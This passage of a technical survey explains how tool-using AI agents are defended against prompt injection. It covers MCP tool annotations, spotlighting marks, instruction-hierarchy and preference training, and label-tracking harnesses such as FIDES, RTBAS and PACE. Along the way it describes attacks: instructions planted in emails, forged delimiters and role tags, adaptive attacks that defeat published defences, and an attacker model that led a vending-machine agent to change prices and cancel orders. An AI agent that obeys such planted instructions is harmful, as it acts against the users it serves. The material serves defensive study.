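None of these proposals has changed the official annotations yet. A large new MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nothing on tool annotations. The most closely related item is a field, cacheScope, that marks certain responses as public or private. It only controls whether shared intermediaries may store those responses, and it doesn't apply to tool call results.

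In July, the new specification also removed protocol-level sessions, which does affect SEP-1913. A server no longer has a built-in way to connect one call with the next, so rules that let sensitivity build up over a session depend on the client to remember the marks and attach them to each request.

The Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and Reichel, is supposed to coordinate the competing proposals. Besides SEP-1913, the maintainers' list from March included a broad set of annotations for governance and user experience (SEP-1984) and three single hints (unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint). Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, said he couldn't see how an early draft of SEP-1984 would change a client's behavior. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and Tool Resolution as drafts. It still leaves open whether results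 should carry annotations at all, and the group can only make recommendations.

SEP-1913 is not among the accepted and final proposals in the Model Context Protocol project's list, which runs to October 2026. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027. Under the schedule the project announced in November, proposals normally have to be final two and a half months before a release, which would mean mid-January. Microsoft also intends to bring its own proposal for labels and policies to the MCP community.

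Meanwhile, companies can use _meta to try out labels without anyone's permission. The maintainers recommend this for new ideas, since real use makes a better case for a field than a design document does. But clients ignore any field they don't recognize. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support for the labels from GitHub's server, but this does not yet cover all of that server's tools or any other servers.

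### Can a client rely on a hint?

The central objection, that clients can't trust a server's annotations, is older than all of these proposals. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. While reviewing the original annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but asked what a client could do with a hint it knows to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer, then at Anthropic and the author of the annotations proposal, went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

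The pessimistic defaults make Hosmer's position hard to reject. With those defaults, a hint can change a compliant client's behavior only by relaxing a check, which is what the operator of a dishonest server wants. A client can usually trust a hint that works as a warning, such as reads_private_data, when a server sets it, but can't conclude anything when a server leaves it out.

As a compromise, MCP kept the annotation fields but calls all of them hints. *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, a page in MCP's Java documentation, warns that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Each client decides which servers to trust, and the maintainers concede that most trust any server the user has installed. That is a weak test, since people install servers for what they can do and seldom check whether the annotations are accurate.

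A client can trust a server without trusting the content it returns. GitHub's server may label everything accurately and still return an issue that a stranger planted. An "untrusted" label on that issue is useful because the client trusts GitHub's label but not the issue's author.

The maintainers answer this objection by distinguishing hints from contracts. A hint can inform a decision, such as whether to show a confirmation, and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If a proposed annotation must be true to be useful, the proposer is asking for a contract, and something like network controls or a sandbox should enforce it. An organisation can base policy on annotations from servers it runs, but the same annotations from an unknown server are informative at best. A policy engine can also compare a hint with other evidence before acting.

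This answers the objection for confirmations, but it doesn't fit SEP-1913 well. A mark that blocks private data from leaving works only if it is accurate, so by the maintainers' own test it belongs partly in the enforcement layer. Microsoft's claim that its checks are deterministic has the same limit. The harness will apply its rules every time, but the result depends on the labels being accurate. Microsoft assumes that an attacker can't manipulate them, which doesn't hold when the attacker controls the server.

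The client's side can write the labels instead. Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the harness and unmodified servers and adds labels to their results, so the harness doesn't depend on a server's description of itself. For each tool, someone who understands it still has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that labels the output and assign a policy. That is reasonable for a company that approves its servers one at a time, but a lot of work for someone who connected a dozen in an afternoon.

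### Who uses annotations

Most servers leave annotations out. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from MCP's official registry, considering only those that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a large software library. Only 195 started and responded. They offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. Of the 195 servers, 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and one offered no tools. In a hand-picked sample of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools were unannotated, so studies of popular servers overstate adoption.

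Those figures exclude remote servers, which were the larger group by August 2026. They also measure only whether annotations are present, so some annotations in the remaining 41.2% may be wrong. Even the project's own example server, Everything, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added the rest on 17 May 2026. Annotations had entered the specification more than a year earlier.

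Dumbris quotes a draft in which the maintainers admit that many clients "don't actually follow the worst-case presumption" for tools without annotations. A likely reason is that a client that followed it strictly would interrupt the user for more than half the tools in Afsar's sample, and users would soon click through the warnings or change clients. Dumbris, who develops a product that adds such checks from outside, describes a cycle in which tool authors skip annotations because clients ignore them, which gives clients more reason to ignore them.

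According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, while companies want far more annotations than exist. As of March 2026, no client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations when asking for approval. The closest feature in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which offers the agent only tools marked read-only. About 17% of the server's users had turned it on.

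## Marking untrusted text for the model to see

MCP's annotations and labels are for the client to check. A harness can also mark untrusted text inside the prompt, where the model reads the mark together with the text. Developers can do this without a new standard or help from the tools' authors, because the harness already knows which text came from a tool. But the mark only works if it changes how the model treats the text.

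### Delimiters, datamarks and encoding

When the office assistant's call to read_inbox returns forty emails, the harness can put delimiters around them, one symbol before and another after, and warn the model in the system message never to obey anything between the two. The harness can also repeat the user's request after the emails, a technique called prompt sandwiching, or give the emails the tool role, which ranks below the user role. A more thorough approach is to change the emails themselves so that every line shows its source.

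Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three kinds of mark at Microsoft, which they call spotlighting as a group:

- Delimiting puts a symbol at each end of the untrusted text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the mark appears between all the words.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

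In each case the system message explains the mark and warns the model not to take instructions from the marked text.

The test used 1,000 documents, each containing a simple planted command to reply with a single keyword. Around 60% of the commands worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo with no defence, and adding a warning without any mark made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8% when it answered questions about them. Encoding lowered it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions.

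Datamarking did not measurably lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model made decoding mistakes, although GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest, and advised against relying on delimiters.

Spotlighting is described as a continuous signal of where text came from, but Google's work on its Gemini models suggests that it works in a cruder way. Google inserted a special token every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of each email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this helped mainly because it broke up the tokens of the planted command, so the model was less likely to recognise the command but could still summarise the email. If that is right, the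 marks protect the model partly by making text harder to read, and they could protect a model less if it reads broken text more fluently.

### When an attacker copies the mark

Hines and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns the system message can insert its delimiters into the untrusted text. A stranger's email could then seem to end the untrusted passage early, much as a user's input becomes part of the command in SQL injection. The harness can prevent this by removing the delimiter from incoming text, or by generating a new random one for each request, which the attacker can't guess in advance. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues suggest a character that the Unicode standard reserves for private use. Ordinary text shouldn't contain it, so the harness can delete any copies without losing anything.

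Role tags need the same care, and a mistake with them can do more damage. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to trust roles both because providers deliberately train them to and because their ordinary training data consists largely of conversations in which the assistant obeys the system message. Text that appears under too high a role therefore gains influence, whether an attacker forged the tag or the harness assigned it by mistake. The harness can also lose marks without an attacker, when it stores a conversation and later resends it to the model.

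A stranger can write in the style of a user even if nobody can forge the mark, and style mattered more than the tag in the models Ye and colleagues examined. A harness can't strip out a style the way it strips out a symbol, so the remaining option is to train the model to give the mark more weight.

### Training models to respect the boundary

OpenAI's researchers compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), they proposed ranking instructions by source and training models to follow the higher-ranking one when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), they used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts, first to imitate correct replies and then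 with rewards based on human preferences. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious.

The hierarchy has worked well against direct injection, where a user tries to override the system or developer message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model followed the hierarchy in 99.99% of automated tests of this kind. Instructions in a stranger's email are an indirect injection, which OpenAI measures separately and which succeeds more often.

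*StruQ* (2024) came closer to the parameterised query that Willison had hoped for. The application passes its instructions and the data separately to a front end, which removes any special delimiters from the data and then uses those delimiters to combine the two in a fixed format. Some of the model's training examples have instructions planted in the data, which the correct answer ignores. The trained models resisted a wide range of attacks written by people, but did less well against optimised attacks, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the wording to make success more likely.

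A successor, *SecAlign* (2024), instead trains the model on a good answer and a bad one for the same input. If an email contains a planted request, the good answer summarises the email as the user asked, and the bad answer follows that request. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good answer more probable relative to the bad one. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), the examples come from existing instruction-training data, so nobody has to write them by hand.

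Optimised attacks had succeeded up to 97% of the time against undefended models. SecAlign stopped the simpler attacks and cut the success rate of optimised ones to less than a quarter of StruQ's. Its developers took this as a hint that secure models might be possible. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) re-tested both methods and confirmed that models using them gave answers about as good as an undefended model's in head-to-head comparisons. On other measures, both methods made the model somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims. The security claims were also overturned a few months later.

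### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, many of them written before the defence existed. The team objected to this because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. They therefore used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person tries an attack, observes the result and revises it, with plenty of computing power and time.

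Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The results for the four that mark untrusted text or train the model to respect the boundary are below.

| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters and a warning | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
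| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on planted instructions | Close to 0% | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on pairs of answers | 2% | 96% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable because they don't all come from the same test. StruQ's test measured only whether an attacker could make the model produce a fixed phrase, while the tests of the other three defences involved agents with tools.

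Separate detectors did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The team also held a competition with more than 500 people, who produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search.

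The results are less damning than they look, for two reasons. As Nasr and colleagues describe it, the spotlighting they tested used delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so the result doesn't directly measure datamarking or encoding. They also gave the attacker favorable conditions. In attacks on detectors, for example, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone emailing an office assistant usually gets no feedback.

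Security researchers deliberately assume a well-informed attacker, though, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once its details become known. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can never prove that a defence is robust, only fail to show that it is broken.

They also drew a lesson from image recognition, where researchers had spent a decade on similar problems. Training a model on a fixed set of attacks did not protect it from new ones. Only training that generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned gave meaningful robustness, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

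### Training against an opponent that learns

OpenAI has since adopted this approach on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model built only to attack other models, which OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defenders. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures, such as successful prompt injections, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could learn to resist by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, and OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6.

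GPT-Red was much better than the automated attackers of 2025. OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public competition and found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-managed vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent and changed a price, ordered a new product to sell at a loss and cancelled another customer's order.

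GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red's help, gave way to only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability. One class of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now worked less than 10% of the time, which is still a useful rate for an attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. The model was also tested against the opponent it had trained against, and going by the lesson from image recognition, that is where it would be expected to do best.

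### How well models resisted in late 2026

OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's automated indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23%. The figure is an average over single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would need 330 attempts to have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published the same month, gives more detailed results. It includes a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes built the benchmark from 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions. Gray Swan also supplied Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice, for the coding and computer-use tests. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's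 additional defences against prompt injection.

| Test | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | Up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% chance within 15 attempts |
| Coding, earlier Shade | Adaptive | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Adaptive | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Computer use (operating a screen) | Adaptive | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
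| Web browsing | Developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

Fable 5.1 did better on the fixed benchmark than any other model shown. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and the rate for most others was between 24% and 53%. But Fable 5.1, which looks almost immune in the first row, failed in nearly every scenario in the third.

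Most of that difference comes from the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, but ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test, harsher than real conditions, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact task or gets 200 attempts without anyone noticing. That is fair for a single company's private agent, but less so for a popular product, where an attacker can practise on their own account.

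The coding results also depend on which model answered. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, for example because it seems to involve hacking, an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the stronger coding test, the older model answered about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This suggests progress, although Shade had practised only on earlier Claude models and had no chance to adapt to Fable 5.1. The 56.87% figure is the relevant one for users, because they get whichever model answers.

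Anthropic can add classifiers that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them. In the stronger coding test, the classifiers cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, no attack succeeded when Anthropic combined the classifiers with auto mode's check on tool calls.

Successful attempts are also unevenly spread across scenarios. With the classifiers on, the earlier Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts. If every attempt had had that chance independently, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 18. Some tasks must be much easier to attack than others, so an average rate is a poor guide to a particular user's risk. For the same reason, the estimate of 330 attempts for GPT-6 Astra could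 be far too high for some tasks and far too low for others.

Newer models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 5, which is older than Fable 5.1, did better in both coding tests, where attacks succeeded in 0.3% and 19.47% of attempts. The Norwegian research centre Simula, in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, criticised Anthropic for placing a decline in resistance beneath a reassuring headline, and noted similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

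Some of the gains are still large. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 doing the same kind of work succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the Fable 5.1 result describes the previous version.

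### What a mark can't settle

Marks are easy to add, and they probably help most when nobody is trying to defeat them. Hines and colleagues describe accidental injections, in which the model acts on an instruction that the writer meant for a human reader. For example, an ordinary email might end with "please forward this to your team", and a mark may be enough to stop the assistant from forwarding it.

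Even if the model always noticed the mark, it also couldn't use the mark to distinguish an attacker's instruction from data the task needs. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The assistant has to take the file's identifier from an untrusted search result and use it in the next call. The same result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. The harness marks the identifier and the request the same way, and both can affect what the assistant does next, even though the identifier fills in a detail of the user's task and the request adds a recipient the user never mentioned.

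A warning to treat marked text as data isn't enough for the model to separate these cases, because data often has to influence actions. The paper classes spotlighting, StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy as early defences that strengthen the boundary at the input, and describes a shift towards checking each proposed call before it runs. With such a check, the harness can block the sending of the copy even if the model falls for the stranger's request. But if the check relies on labels, the harness has to identify which parts of the call came from untrusted text, even though the model has mixed that text with the rest of its input.

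## Carrying labels from a tool output to the next action

A harness can label an email as untrusted when it arrives, but this does little good unless the harness also labels any new output, such as a call to send_email, that the model writes after reading the email along with the rest of its input. Information-flow control provides this second label by labelling data, carrying the labels through every computation and checking them before an action. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value from one instruction to the next, but nobody can follow a sentence through a language model in that way.

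In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft proposed FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which keeps the labels and the checks in the harness. The model still selects which actions to attempt, but it can't change a label or skip a check, so the checks work the same way whether or not instructions in a stranger's email have changed the model's behavior.

### Two labels and the rule for combining them

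In FIDES, each piece of data has a pair of labels, written (i, S). The first, i, is the trust label, T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The second, S, is the confidentiality label in its finer form, a set of permitted readers, which is everyone for public data. When the harness combines two pieces of data, it computes the new pair with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

(i₁, S₁) ⊔ (i₂, S₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, S₁ ∩ S₂)

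Here i₁ ⊔ i₂ is T (trusted) if i₁ and i₂ are both T, and U (untrusted) otherwise. Only people who may read every input may read the result. A join therefore never makes a label less strict.

The harness uses this rule whenever new data appears:

- Text that the model writes gets the join of the labels on everything in its input: ℓ(output) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ). The harness can't tell which messages the model actually used, so it counts them all.
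- A tool output gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and whatever data the tool read.

The system message and the user's request normally start as (T, everyone). Before a tool runs, the harness can then apply two checks:

1. **Trusted action.** If the tool has consequences, the join of the labels on the call and its arguments must have T as its first part.
2. **Permitted flow.** If the tool sends data to a set of people R, then R ⊆ S must hold for each argument it sends. In other words, every recipient must already be a permitted reader.

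With only the permitted-flow check, a prompt injection can still trigger a call, but the damage is limited because the call can only send data to people already entitled to it. The trusted-action check alone would let the assistant send private data to someone new as long as nothing untrusted had influenced the call, which is reasonable if the user asked for the data to go there.

The permitted-flow check also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would have been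 {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply.

### The office assistant with labels

Suppose the office assistant's harness infers the readers of each email from its sender and recipients. It trusts mail from colleagues whose addresses the mail server has authenticated, and nobody else's. Three of the week's forty emails then have these labels:

| Email | Trust label | Permitted readers |
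|---|---|---|
| Manager's note, with a link to the meeting agenda | Trusted | User, manager |
| Salary letter from the personnel department | Trusted | User, personnel officer |
| Sales pitch from a stranger | Untrusted | User, stranger |

The join of these three is (U, {user}), and adding the other 37 emails can't make it less restrictive. If the harness applies both checks to send_email and the permitted-flow check to fetch_page, the conversation goes as follows.

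| Event | Harness's decision | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the week's mail | None needed | (T, everyone) |
| The model calls read_inbox | Allow | (T, everyone) |
| The forty emails arrive | None needed | (U, {user}) |
| The model calls fetch_page to open the agenda | Refuse, because the site's owner is not a permitted reader | (U, {user}) |
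| The model writes the summary | Show it to the user | (U, {user}) |
| The next morning, the user asks the assistant to tell the manager they will attend | None needed | (U, {user}) |
| The model calls send_email with the manager's address | Refuse, because the call fails both checks | (U, {user}) |

The last refusal would be right if the stranger's pitch had prompted the email, or if the email contained the user's salary. But the user asked for this email, and it contains only confirmation that they will attend. The harness can't distinguish these cases because anything the model writes after reading the mail gets the same label.

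The checks block many other harmless requests. The assistant can't email a caterer to order lunch, even if the order has nothing to do with the mail. It can't email the summary even to the user's own address, because that passes the permitted-flow check but fails the trusted-action check. If the user had asked for the email to the manager in a new conversation, both checks would have passed.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser email policy that allows a call if it passes either check. Any message containing an untrusted link fails the permitted-flow check, because a link can carry data out. Under this policy, the assistant could email the user a summary without links, but it still couldn't answer the manager, who isn't allowed to read the salary letter.

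In over-tainting, or label creep, labels spread to everything the model writes, including text that doesn't depend on the untrusted or private data, until the agent can do very little. The harness could avoid this by loosening labels that seem too strict, but then an attacker would only have to make an injected call look harmless.

### Hiding tool outputs in variables

FIDES reduces over-tainting by keeping some data away from the model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation keeps its old label because the model hasn't read the stored data. The model can still use the name as an argument in a later call, and the harness fills in the data just before the tool runs.

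Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward the latest three emails to the manager. The harness stores the emails as #mail_0, and the model calls send_email with the manager's address and #mail_0 as the body. The call and the address both have the label (T, everyone), since the model chose them from the user's request alone. The body may still be untrusted and private. The harness can apply a more precise policy that requires a trusted call and recipient but accepts an untrusted body. An instruction planted in one of the emails would reach the manager as text, but it couldn't change who receives the message.

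The harness can also hide only part of a tool output. If it labels the date and authenticated sender of each email as trusted, but not the subject or body, the model sees a list of dates and senders with variables in place of the subjects and bodies.

This works well when the assistant only has to move data around. For summaries, FIDES gives the hidden text to a second, isolated model that has no tools and stores its answer in another variable. The remaining requests are those where the next step depends on what the hidden text contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one, so the assistant has to learn something from the emails before it can decide whether to create the event.

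FIDES lets the agent ask the isolated model a question that allows only certain answers, such as yes or no. The software that generates the isolated model's output blocks any other answer, so an attacker who controls the emails that model reads can affect the answer but can't pass on a sentence of instructions. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice from k options at most log₂ k bits. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

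In the example, the main model receives only the fact that there is a meeting request. It then has the isolated model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. A stranger can still cause an unwanted calendar event, and can choose its time and guests unless the policy also requires trusted arguments. Asking many questions also weakens the restriction, because twenty yes-or-no answers can carry twenty bits of information.

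### What FIDES costs on AgentDojo

Researchers commonly test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an agent using tools in four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as booking a well-reviewed hotel or paying a bill, and a separate set of attacker goals. Testers pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, and plant an instruction to carry out the attacker's goal in data that the agent will read. Small programs then measure usefulness by checking whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and security by checking whether it achieved the attacker's.

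Costa and colleagues planted instructions from an attacker who knows the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES but without its checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening variables and following the instructions inside them. When the harness enforced the checks, none succeeded.

That zero depends on what Costa and colleagues counted as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successes, which they excluded on inspection. They excluded calls that AgentDojo counted even though the harness had blocked them, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, for instance by making the agent praise a particular destination. FIDES doesn't try to prevent that last kind, so it wouldn't stop a stranger's email from putting the wrong bank details in a summary.

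The team's second decision was to mark a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, because AgentDojo doesn't supply labels. This made the labels correct by construction for these attacks. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a developer would get them right.

The loss in usefulness is easier to measure. The table shows the share of user tasks that agents using o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, completed when nobody was attacking.

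| Harness | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Checks, with all tool outputs shown to the model | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| Checks, with FIDES's variables | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

Over-tainting is a serious problem. In the second row, the checks alone stop the agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do. Adding variables raised task completion by about 16 percentage points, but by only 8 with GPT-4o, partly because that model often confused the variables' names or failed to use the isolated model. Travel was the exception. Many of its tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data made the work harder with no benefit.

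The remaining loss of about 23 points is a lot for a product, though Costa and colleagues describe it as modest. Much of it is unavoidable under these policies. In the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of tasks require the agent to read untrusted data before it can choose its next step. Paying a bill is typical, because the file with the bill also contains the instructions for paying it. The version they tested left out the restricted answers, so the figures don't show how much those would help.

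### FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework

In 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, and says it works only in Python so far. Developers label what each tool returns and set limits on the tools that take actions. One setting prevents a tool from running in an untrusted conversation, and another caps how confidential the conversation may be for the tool to run. If a call breaks a limit, the harness can block it or ask the user to approve it. Developers can also run the system without enforcement to see which calls it would have stopped.

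The framework hides untrusted tool outputs in variables by default. If a developer turns this off, a single untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted, which Microsoft lists as a current limitation.

The release replaces the confidentiality label's set of permitted readers with three levels: public, private and user identity (which covers things like credentials). Levels are much easier for developers to assign, but they can't express that the manager may read one email and the stranger another. An office assistant built this way would apply the same confidentiality cap on send_email to every recipient, unless its developer added another check.

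By default, the framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing safely, which is true of the trust label but not the confidentiality label. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the framework treats the files as public, and a cap on confidentiality won't stop the agent from publishing them.

### Working out which text mattered

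Besides hiding data, a harness can reduce over-tainting by showing the model less of the conversation, so that its output can have a less restrictive label. When the user asks the assistant to confirm attendance, only the manager's note matters. If the harness could establish that, it could ignore the label on the sales pitch.

Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this called permissive information-flow analysis. It searches for a smaller set of inputs from which the model gives an equally good response, has the model generate the response from that set alone, and labels the response based on those inputs. The new label is justified because the model never saw the inputs that the harness left out. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, object that the search takes too many model calls. A simple version has to try every combination of inputs, and even the optimised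 version needs 16 to 64 extra calls when there are four to six levels of label. They also point out that the method labels a single response and doesn't explain how to carry labels through a series of tool calls.

RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System) predicts which passages the next action needs instead of searching for them. A program called a dependency screener makes this prediction before each step. The harness combines the labels of the chosen passages and removes every passage whose label is stricter than the combined label. The model then writes its tool call from the remaining passages. If the call still breaks the policy, the harness asks the user to confirm it.

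For the reply to the manager, the screener should pick only the manager's note and the user's request. The harness then removes the sales pitch and the salary letter, and it allows the email because the labels of the two remaining items join to (T, {user, manager}).

A screener will sometimes pick the wrong passages, but its mistakes shouldn't improperly loosen a label, because the label still accounts for all the text the model reads. If the screener includes the sales pitch unnecessarily, the conversation stays untrusted and the user gets a needless question. If it leaves out something the task needs, the model may fail at the task. A stranger might still influence which passages the screener picks, since the screener reads the whole conversation.

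Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses a second language model to identify which passages matter. The second uses a small open model to measure how strongly each passage affects the output, then passes the measurements to a classifier. On AgentDojo, both stopped every attack that broke the policy. Under attack, the first lowered the share of tasks completed by less than 1 point compared with an undefended agent, and the second lowered it by about 3 points. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively. The team trained the classifier on 40 AgentDojo cases, so its results on that benchmark may be somewhat inflated.

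The agent did worse than average on Slack, completing only 22% of tasks with the first screener and 33% with the second. Many of those tasks involve reading a web page and acting on what it contains, so the relevant text is untrusted and no screener can remove it. The test harness skipped any call that would normally need the user's approval, and some of these tasks would have succeeded if the user had approved the calls. The language-model screener also increased the average time for a banking task from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and slightly more than doubled its cost.

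In 37 tests with private data, RTBAS reduced unnecessary confirmations from 30% of cases, when the user was asked about every call, to 8% with the language-model screener and 16% with the classifier. The screener's labels exactly matched the researchers' own 70% of the time and the classifier's 57%, so a confirmation message based on these labels could name the wrong kind of private data.

### Checking each argument against the user's request

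Even an accurate label can't distinguish a file identifier that the task needs from an instruction planted in the same search result. An agent can tell them apart only by checking them against what the user asked for.

PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement) uses the request as evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, published in October, describe a harness that freezes each tool call just before it runs and compares every argument with the values it has already recorded. If an argument matches an earlier value, the harness links it to that value's source. It then makes two checks:

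- The path check looks for a recorded route from an untrusted or protected source to an unsafe effect, and tries to cut it, usually by blocking the call.
- The effect check compares what the call would do with what the user's request authorises, including the resource, the arguments and the budget. The harness derives this authority only from the request, so text in an email can't extend it.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three current models. On AgentDojo, they report the most successful group of attacks for each model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE reduced that group's success rate from 100% to 8.1%, while the share of user tasks completed fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. Across all eight benchmarks, usefulness fell by at most three points. An automated search that revised its attacks after each attempt succeeded on 21 of 30 targets with no defence and on none with PACE.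 Because the sample is small, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11%.

The most informative experiment switched the checks on and off separately. The table shows the AgentDojo results with Qwen-3.8-27B, a smaller open model, on selected cases.

| Version | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
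| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full PACE | 0% | 67.2% |

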